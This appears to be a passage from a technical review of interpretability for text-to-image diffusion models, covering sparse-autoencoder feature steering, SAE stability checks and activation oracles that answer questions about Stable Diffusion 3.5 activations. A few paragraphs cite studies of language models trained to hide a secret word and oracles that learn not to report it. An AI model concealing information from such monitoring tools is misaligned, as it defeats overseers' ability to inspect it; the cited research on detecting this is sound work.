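A harder test, RIEBench, transfers a visual property from one picture to another. For example, the researchers generate a bunny and a pig from the same starting noise and outline both animals. They then run the bunny prompt again, subtracting features that were stronger in the bunny and adding features that were stronger in the pig. Across 296 hand-checked examples, editing SAE features matched the target prompt better than editing neurons or transferring activations directly, for the same amount of visual change, in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes just moved elsewhere.

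Direct transfer was still "highly effective", in the researchers' words, and the SAE edit approaches it as more features are transferred. The dictionary's main benefit is that it lets one transfer only a small part of the difference.

The dictionaries also work on ordinary multi-step SDXL without retraining, but the effect of an edit depends on which of guidance's two passes it changes. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both passes had no visible effect, even at double strength, because guidance doesn't amplify a change that both share. Adding the feature only to the pass with the prompt worked, and subtracting it from the other pass as well worked best.

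### Flux and a cheaper dictionary

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. The first SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features were *dead*, meaning practically never active. A few directions in FLUX.1's activations vary far more than the rest, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by describing only those. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

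They compared these SAEs with ITDA, which builds a dictionary of activations by going through the data and adding each activation that the existing entries reconstruct poorly. ITDA uses a search algorithm instead of an encoder, so building the dictionary takes minutes. At similar sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the SAEs.

To compare interpretability, Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe what the pictures that most strongly activated a feature had in common, then used it in a separate call to judge whether the description fitted individual pictures. SAEs and ITDA scored about the same. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few had exceptionally high scores. Although the scores didn't show it, the researchers noticed by eye that ITDA features tended to represent general properties such as colour and texture, while SAE features more often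 represented objects such as hats and faces.

The study tested steering only with SAE features, and only through examples, so it doesn't show which method steers best. An anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. We therefore can't tell from a feature's name which pictures its direction will work in.

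### Finding a feature with a text query

Anyone who wants to make a dress red first has to find a suitable feature among thousands. RIEBench finds features by comparing two pictures, so it needs a picture that already has the desired property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, use a text query instead:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and, for each feature, find the 64 in which it is strongest. Cut out a small patch around the strongest position in each one. Features active in fewer than 64 pictures drop out.
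2. Embed the patches with SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places images and text in one space. Average the embeddings, giving more weight to patches where the feature is stronger, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Embed the query and choose the feature whose average patch embedding is most similar to it.
4. Generate the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise, adding the feature's direction inside an outline of the object.

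If $P_{ij}$ is patch $j$ of feature $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the feature's strength there and $E$ gives the SigLIP 2 embedding at length 1, the second step computes

$$v_i \propto \sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij})$$

The edit in the last step changes the activation $h$ at position $p$ and denoising step $t$ to

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

$M_p$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, $\hat u$ is the unit vector in the feature's direction, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$. With a strength $\rho$ of 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation.

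A *direct* query such as "red dress" can match a feature for dresses of any colour. Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate for "red" and one for "dress", with the query at (0.6, 0.8), a feature for dresses at (0, 1) and a feature for red things at (1, 0). The dress feature matches the query better, with a similarity of 0.8 against 0.6 for the red one. But adding the dress feature to a picture of a dress probably won't make the dress red.

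A *contrastive* query subtracts the embedding of a reference text, here "dress". If "dress" is at (0, 1), the difference is (0.6, −0.2), or about (0.95, −0.32) after rescaling to unit length. The similarity is now 0.95 for the red feature and −0.32 for the dress feature. If the original prompt asks for a green dress, the reference is "green dress".

### Good reconstruction with few usable features

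Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, across two one-step diffusion transformers (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input or starting the training. They recorded how many features were in use during training. They then sampled 184 features from each SAE and counted how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures.

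An SAE could reconstruct activations well without learning a useful dictionary. In an early layer of Nitro, one SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were in use, and only 0.5% of the sampled features were active in enough pictures. In a late layer, another SAE explained less of the variance, 94.5%, but virtually all its features were in use, and 99.5% of the sampled features were active in enough pictures. As with FLUX.1, a few features may be enough to reconstruct activations that vary mostly in a few directions.

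The 64-picture requirement also excludes good features for rare things. A perfect "yak" feature would fail it if yaks appeared in 1% of the pictures. Searching 10,000 pictures, as D-Scope does for retrieval, lowers the share of pictures in which a thing must appear from 6.4% to 0.64%.

The team steered each generator with 15 dictionaries, all from a middle layer. The dictionaries had between 373 and 18,298 searchable features, and those with the fewest gave the weakest edits. But among the 12 larger dictionaries for Nitro, those with more searchable features tended to do worse.

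### One direction compared with a paired-image reference

The steering test has 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The concepts cover colour, material, pattern, appearance (such as curly hair) and state (such as an open umbrella). The original prompt leaves the property unspecified in half the contexts and specifies a different one in the other half. Xu and colleagues measured how much each edit increased the SigLIP 2 similarity between the object's region and the query.

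Their reference method requires a second picture, generated from a prompt that describes the desired result. It averages the activations over the object's region in each run and uses the difference as its direction. This direction can combine many features, and it relies on the second picture, which D-Scope doesn't use. The gains below are in thousandths. The third generator is the slower SANA model that was SANA-Sprint's teacher, and it reuses SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

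| Generator | Direct query, average | Contrastive query, average | Contrastive query, best dictionary | Paired-image reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| SANA teacher | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |

With the best dictionary, a single direction reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the reference's gain. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, the figures were 79%, 69% and 82%. Colours and patterns were easier to change than an object's state or shape.

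Xu and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the picture changed, with lower scores meaning less change. On SANA-Sprint, the best dictionary's edits scored 0.166 and the reference's scored 0.147. Generating from the new prompt without editing the activations gave about the same gain as the reference but scored 0.393, so editing the activations preserved the rest of the picture better than rewriting the prompt did.

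### Choosing the best strength for each case

The 86% depends on how the researchers chose the strength. For each case and starting noise, they tried ten values of $\rho$ from 0.05 to 1.5 and counted only the picture with the highest gain. Part of that gain may be due to chance. If three strengths changed the score by −2, 0 and +5 for no systematic reason, the recorded gain would be 5, although the average change was only 1.

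Choosing the best strength also raised the reference's score, but the percentage can still be too high. Suppose a feature typically gains 15 and the reference 25, which is 60%. If choosing the best strength adds 10 to both, the percentage rises to 25/35, or 71%. The 86% therefore applies to a user who makes ten pictures and keeps the one that SigLIP 2 scores highest, and doesn't show what a fixed strength would achieve.

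SigLIP 2 also selected the feature and the strength, and computed the final score. If it mistakes a reddish background for a red dress, that mistake may influence both selections and inflate the score. The main comparison doesn't include random directions with strengths selected from the same ten options, which would show how much of the gain any disturbance could produce.

Comparing the two kinds of query provides a partial control. Both had the same choice of strengths, but contrastive queries gained 40% more on SANA-Sprint, so the choice of feature mattered. A separate experiment on suppressing styles had a better control. Reversing a feature chosen for a style stopped a classifier from recognising that style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro's. Using another style's feature instead did so in only 3.5% and 1.2%. These figures are also somewhat favourable, because they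 come from the best dictionary for each generator among those that preserved other styles and objects.

### Different training runs give different dictionaries

Even when a feature can be used to change the image, it may not be a unit the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on a language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the 131,000 features appeared in both runs. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

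Vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of only about 0.5 for SAEs trained on the image encoder DINOv2, where identical dictionaries would score 1. It tries to fix this by building each direction from real embeddings, as Bohacek and colleagues did. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the evidence that this works. The constrained SAEs all started training from the same directions, so their similarity at the end doesn't show that the constraint made them similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter goal. With unlimited data, independent runs should produce nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries.

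Other evidence suggests the disagreement is less serious than the 30% figure implies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Similarly, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most active features of an image–text model were much more stable than the rest.

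Unstable features can also span a stable subspace together. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds the same two rotated by 45 degrees. The cosine similarity between directions from different runs is at most 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features often reflect subspaces that recur across runs.

This instability is mostly harmless for image editing, because a direction that reliably turns dresses red is useful even if another run wouldn't have found it. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the generator represents "red" with that direction.

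### Nameable features from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model described each feature and then used the description to identify the words that activated it. In many settings, its scores on this task were similar to those for the trained models. One possible reason is that text is already made of sparse, meaningful units, and a random network preserves some of this structure.

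The scores did not reflect one difference between the features. In the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models, features in every layer mostly responded to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language models but restricted the SAEs. In one version, each direction could turn at most 37 degrees from its random starting value. On Gemma and Llama, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that training found the model's own directions. Some of the tens of thousands of random directions may be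 close enough to the desired change.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. TopK, the type Surkov and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

The real networks that Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. tested were all language models. Shabalin et al. acknowledge that their scoring of FLUX.1 features might reward simple properties such as colour. Chen et al. used an untrained denoiser as a control for an image generator, but they were testing probes, not SAEs.

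### Simpler ways to steer

On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for language models that Xu and colleagues cite, SAE steering did worse than prompting and other simple methods. They also cite a reply by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who distinguish features that respond to a concept from features that produce it when their direction is added. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering. D-Scope chooses features by how they respond to a concept, which may explain why better-matched features didn't reliably leave the rest of the image unchanged.

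The evidence on image generators is mixed. SAE features did better than direct transfer in most of RIEBench, but the paired-image reference beat D-Scope's best dictionary on all three generators. Yeung and colleagues also found that steering with the difference between average activations worked about as well as steering with their dictionaries. All three of these simple methods require activations for the desired result, while D-Scope needs only a text query once someone has trained the SAE and indexed its features.

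### Training with labels

Another solution is to use labels or text descriptions to connect features with concepts. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, first train an ordinary SAE on the bottleneck of generators for faces, dogs and churches. For each concept, they then learn a linear map from the feature strengths $z$ to a change in the activation:

$$\Delta h = W z + b$$

Training uses 1,000 real images and the CLIP-based objective from Kwon and colleagues' bottleneck edits. CASL takes the features with the largest weights in $W$ as the features for that concept. To edit with a single feature $i$, CASL adds $\alpha\,z_i\,w_i$, where $w_i$ is that feature's column of $W$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

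The researchers used classifiers to measure how much each attribute changed, then divided the change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. For "smiling", CASL scored 4.5, compared with 3.4 for the best of five editing methods. For "big nose", the scores were 1.06 and 1.04, a difference too small to matter with 32 pictures per attribute and widely varying results. The score also counts changes in either direction, so removing a smile would count as much as adding one.

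Using 16 features instead of one raised the accuracy of classifying the five attributes from 66–76% to 82–99%. But editing more features at once made the edits less precise, so the set of features that best recognised a concept wasn't the best one for changing it.

In CASL, the SAE supplies only the strength $z_i$ of an edit. The direction $w_i$ comes from a new map trained to produce that edit. A feature could therefore score well even if its own decoder direction had no effect on the image, so CASL's edits don't show that the SAE's directions can change it.

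Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, use labels to train the SAE itself, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They assign each concept to the feature that best distinguishes it, then continue training with an extra penalty on pictures that contain the concept:

$$-\log \sigma(v_c)$$

Here $v_c$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The penalty falls from 0.69 at a score of 0 to 0.02 at a score of 4, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly to its concept. Cassano and colleagues can then erase a concept by reversing one feature. On a benchmark for erasing objects, they report a 9.22% improvement over the best earlier SAE method.

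Unlike CASL's edit, this one uses the SAE's own decoder, so it tests the feature's direction. But the labels forced the dictionary to have one feature for concepts such as "bear", so the presence of that feature doesn't show that Stable Diffusion already represented bears with a single direction. The method also needs a list of concepts in advance, so it can't guarantee a feature for any concept not on the list.

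## Asking a diffusion model's activations questions in plain language

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations, so the same oracle can describe the weather, the camera angle or the colour of a hat. Nearest-neighbour methods such as LatentLens return stored words for one patch at a time, while an oracle can combine information from the whole picture. But a language model can also give a sensible answer without using the activations.

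### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers for language models, extending a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input consists of a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation. In an early layer, the researchers add each activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

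$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 50), the result is (3, 9). The oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes/no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. It was then tested on different tasks, including naming a secret word that language models had learned to hint at without ever writing. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

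### A reader for Stable Diffusion 3.5

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built an oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer, and called it DAO. It answers questions about the finished picture from activations recorded during generation. The reader is Llama 3.1 8B, which normally takes only text, so DAO needs a connector, as a vision-language model does:

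1. Record the activations of one block at one denoising step, in the pass with the prompt. They form a 32 × 32 grid with 1,536 numbers at each position.
2. Combine neighbouring positions with convolutional layers, which halve the grid twice to 8 × 8. This leaves 64 vectors, and a final layer converts each to the 4,096 numbers that Llama requires.
3. Rescale the vectors and put them in place of 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question.
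4. Let Llama write the answer.

For training, the team generated one picture from each of 500,000 prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can process images, wrote about five question-answer pairs per picture, or 2.5 million in total. Two of the five are about details stated in the prompt, such as what the person is repairing in "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell". The other three are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter in a picture of "capital letter a".

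Training adjusted the connector and a *LoRA*, a set of small matrices added to Llama's fixed weights. For the first 1,000 training steps, only the connector changed, so that Llama wouldn't learn to ignore the placeholders before they contained anything useful.

The researchers trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Stable Diffusion 3.5 mixes image and noise linearly, with noise weights of 0.91, 0.77 and 0.47 at these steps, so the latent image is still mostly noise at the middle step.

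### Comparing the reader with the predicted clean image

The reading test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions about stated details and 3,000 about unstated ones. Yamamoto and colleagues compared DAO with three baselines. One was DAO without activations, which shows how often the question alone is enough for a correct guess. Another was DAO with activations from a different picture. The third was Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a vision-language model that answered from the predicted clean image at the same step. These are the shares of correct answers at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash:

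| Reader | Stated in the prompt | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| DAO without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model, predicted clean image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO | 55.3% | 66.6% |

DAO also beat all three baselines at steps 13 and 21. Its accuracy stayed about the same on stated details and tended to rise on unstated ones.

Shuffling is a better control than removing the activations because DAO still gets the kind of input it trained on. If DAO had only learned which answers are common, another picture's activations would have worked equally well. The drop to 22.2% for stated details and 37.5% for unstated ones therefore shows that DAO uses information from the particular run. The shuffled scores also show that unstated details are easier to guess. DAO's raw score was lower for stated details than for unstated ones, but its lead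 over the shuffled version was slightly larger (33 points versus 29).

The comparison with the vision-language model is less even. DAO had trained on 2.5 million questions of this kind, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurry predicted images. A fairer comparison would first train the same vision-language model on predicted clean images with the same questions. The result shows that DAO can extract details that a general model of similar size can't make out in the predicted image, but it doesn't show that the image lacks those details.

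DAO also misses much of the information in the prompt. A language model given the prompt answered roughly 80–90% of the questions about details stated in it. DAO reads only the image tokens, and some of the missing information may be in the text tokens, which also change during generation in this model. Yamamoto and colleagues describe an October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues that read the text tokens instead, using pictures of one person each. It found that these tokens also contained substantial information about the finished picture at early steps.

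### Recovering the prompt and guessing the rest

Oracles for language models can score well by reconstructing the text that the model was processing and then answering from that text, a shortcut known as *text inversion*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this on factual questions from earlier evaluations of such oracles. A trained oracle answered 64% correctly from Llama 3's activations, the same share that Llama 3 answered correctly when given the text.

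Li and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about invented people. Readers that hadn't learned these facts never recovered them from the model's activations. When a reader had learned the facts but the model under study hadn't, the reader still stated some of them.

A diffusion oracle could take a similar shortcut by recovering the prompt and predicting the rest from it. Suppose the generator makes a door blue in 70% of pictures when the prompt doesn't give a colour. An oracle that had learned this pattern could answer "blue" whenever it detected a door in the prompt, and be right 70% of the time without using any information about the door in this picture. The shuffled baseline can't rule this out, because shuffling also replaces the information about the prompt.

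Yamamoto and colleagues partly addressed the problem with two more baselines: a language model given the prompt, and a vision-language model given both the prompt and the predicted clean image. DAO beat both at every step on details the prompt didn't state. But neither baseline was trained on Stable Diffusion's images, so neither could learn what it tends to draw. The rise in DAO's accuracy between steps is better evidence that it uses more than the prompt, since the prompt and Stable Diffusion's tendencies stay the same throughout a run.

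A direct test would be to generate many pictures from one prompt with different starting noises and check whether DAO's answers change with the pictures. The reading test used each prompt only once. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) recommends that evaluations of language-model oracles include both a test without activations and tasks on which text inversion can't help. DAO has been tested without activations, and varying the noise would provide a task on which text inversion can't help.

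### Properties that become readable early and late

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions about unstated details into 12 categories to see when different kinds of information become readable. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy rose little for lighting, viewpoint, and the placement and presence of objects, but much more for texture, the exact type of an object or animal, clothing, hair and colour. Accuracy on colour and material rose sharply between steps 6 and 13, while accuracy on the number of objects rose mainly between steps 13 and 21.

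The researchers conclude that layout, lighting and viewpoint are established relatively early. This broadly agrees with the commitment times from prompt switching, although a new prompt can still change a property that is already readable. Colour seems to be an exception to this agreement, because Sammani and colleagues found that it settled early. But DAO's colour category includes hair, clothes and small objects as well as the overall palette.

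A small rise in score across steps doesn't by itself show that a property was readable early. If the correct answer to 80% of questions about an object's presence were "yes", a reader that always output "yes" would score 80% at every step. Shuffled-activation scores for each category would reveal this, but the reported shuffled scores combine all categories. Each step also has its own reader, trained only once, so some differences between steps may come from variation between training runs.

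Low accuracy is also ambiguous because, as Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge, DAO may fail to read information that is present in the activations. Their connector compresses 1,024 visual tokens into 64 vectors, which could blur small textures or merge neighbouring objects. This compression can't fully explain the low scores at early steps, since the readers for later steps use the same design and score higher.

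Language-model oracles have such blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94% of the time, while one trained on the model hiding the word recovered it only 35% of the time. Probes could still decode the word from the second oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle, but it had learned during training not to report a word that was always present.

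A yes/no question can also fail to show what an oracle has detected in a model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model's reasoning was biased towards pleasing the user. Its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to say "no". But when the researchers ranked the cases by how highly the oracle scored "yes" relative to "no", a biased case ranked above an unbiased one 83% of the time.

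### Training the generator to change the answers

If DAO's answers depend on information that shapes the picture, changing the generator until DAO gives a different answer should change the picture too. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a LoRA to Stable Diffusion and training it through DAO. For a pencil sketch, they asked what medium the image was made in, with "Pencil" as the desired answer $a^+$ and "Photography" as the undesired answer $a^-$. Training minimised

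$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(\ell(a^+)-\ell(a^-))}\bigr)$$

averaged over three questions, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability that DAO gives to each token of an answer. The loss is 0.69 if DAO finds both answers equally likely and 0.05 if $\ell(a^+)$ is higher by 3. A second term kept DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original ones.

DAO read only step 6 during training, but the LoRA was active at all 28 steps when the test pictures were generated. The team trained one LoRA for each of eight attributes: four artistic styles, sepia tones, a minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain. They compared this method with two others. One replaced DAO with the vision-language model, which read the predicted clean image. The other was Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains a LoRA from opposing phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as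 a photograph".

A method can succeed easily if it may replace the entire picture, so the researchers limited the average visual change, measured with a score called DreamSim (0 means identical). GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each picture had the attribute. The table gives the average success rates:

| Method | Change up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
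| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| DAO | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The vision-language model used the same training procedure, so DAO's advantage over it comes from the reader and its input. Optimising against a neural network can produce changes that fool the network without changing the picture as intended. Here a separate model recognised the intended attributes, so DAO's answers must depend at least partly on activations that influence the picture.

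DAO's lead over Concept Sliders at the tightest limit is less certain than their scores of 0.406 and 0.168 suggest. The researchers tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 for DAO, but only 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Concept Sliders. If a slider's weakest setting changed the pictures too much, or had no effect within the limit, it received the unsteered pictures' score. This may be why Concept Sliders scored zero for ink drawing, anime and pencil sketch. A finer range of strengths could raise its score, and the two methods were close at the loosest limit. The researchers also used the same 32 prompts per attribute to choose strengths and to score the methods, which favours all the methods to some extent.

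All eight attributes affect most or all of the picture, so the experiment gives little support to DAO's answers about small details, such as how many balloons someone is holding. It also doesn't show that the generator normally produces pencil sketches the way the LoRA does.

### Tracing an attribute to parts of the generator

The third experiment used DAO to find which parts of the generator contribute to an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues divided the first 21 blocks into 1,375 components, mainly attention heads and the small networks (MLPs) that process each visual token after attention. For each head, they counted the contributions from image and text tokens separately. They generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed in one attribute, such as whether a door was red or blue.

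Replacing every component in turn would take a lot of computation, so they estimated the effects with gradients, a method called *attribution patching*. Let $M$ be DAO's log-probability for "red door" minus its log-probability for "blue door". If component $c$ produces $w_c^{\text{red}}$ in one run and $w_c^{\text{blue}}$ in the other, its score is

$$s_c = \bigl(w_c^{\text{red}}-w_c^{\text{blue}}\bigr)\cdot \bar g_c$$

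where $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the component's output. If the output differs by (0, 2) between the runs and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the score is 0.6. Because the gradient changes between the two runs, the researchers averaged it over 32 points along the way.

The scores are only estimates of what would change DAO's answer, so the team then intervened on the generator. They took the highest-scoring components and replaced their outputs in one run with those from the other run, at every denoising step. A swap succeeded if the finished picture took on the other run's value of the attribute. The test covered five attributes, with 16 pairs of pictures for each:

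| Components chosen by | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Vision-language model | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.588 | 0.600 |
| DAO | 0.562 | 0.650 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

With four components, DAO succeeded in 45 of the 80 pairs and the vision-language model in 26. Artistic style, wetness and colour saturation accounted for nearly all of the difference. The two tied on the main subject, and DAO succeeded in only one more pair on door colour.

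A successful swap shows the components matter, but they may carry much of the picture, not just the attribute. The MLPs in early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute. Copying their outputs at every step could transfer other properties of the second picture along with the colour of its door.

The researchers tested specificity by training LoRAs that could change only eight components. Averaged over four changes, such as red doors to blue, the success rate was 0.344 with the target attribute's top-scoring components, 0.169 with another attribute's and 0.081 with random ones. The top-scoring components are therefore somewhat specific to their attribute, but those chosen for a different attribute were still about half as effective.

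As generation progressed, attention to text tokens accounted for a smaller share of the total attribution score, as in Mazur and colleagues' analysis with transcoders. The top four components accounted for a growing share. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the generator comes to rely less on the prompt and more on the image it has already formed.

### How far to trust an answer

A user can't tell from DAO's average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. Language-model oracles often sound certain when they are wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle about a model solving a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. In one test, about half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. DAO's reading test used only specific questions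 with definite answers, so it doesn't show how well DAO would handle broad questions such as "What is unusual about this picture?"

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four language-model oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* and found that an oracle's stated numerical confidence did not predict whether its answer was right. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was much more informative, and scoring each possible answer directly worked better still when the possible answers were known. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle named a secret word correctly in 46.6% of cases. It was right in 94.3% of the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, but those made up only 19.4% of the total.

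Checking for agreement can't reveal a guess that the reader makes every time, such as "blue" for every door. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes using one model to reconstruct the original text from the activations without seeing the question, and another to answer from that text alone. For an image generator, the first model could write a caption that people could check against the finished picture. The second model could still guess details missing from the caption, but people could tell that those details didn't come from the first model.

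The grading of DAO's answers also adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and reference answers, graded the main reading test, and judged the pictures in both causal experiments. Gemini agreed with it on more than 90% of DAO's answers at step 6, so a preference for its own wording can't explain DAO's lead there. But both models graded against the same reference answers, and Yamamoto and colleagues didn't compare any of the judgements with people's. They also tested only one generator and trained each reader once, so we don't know how much the results would vary with another generator or training run.
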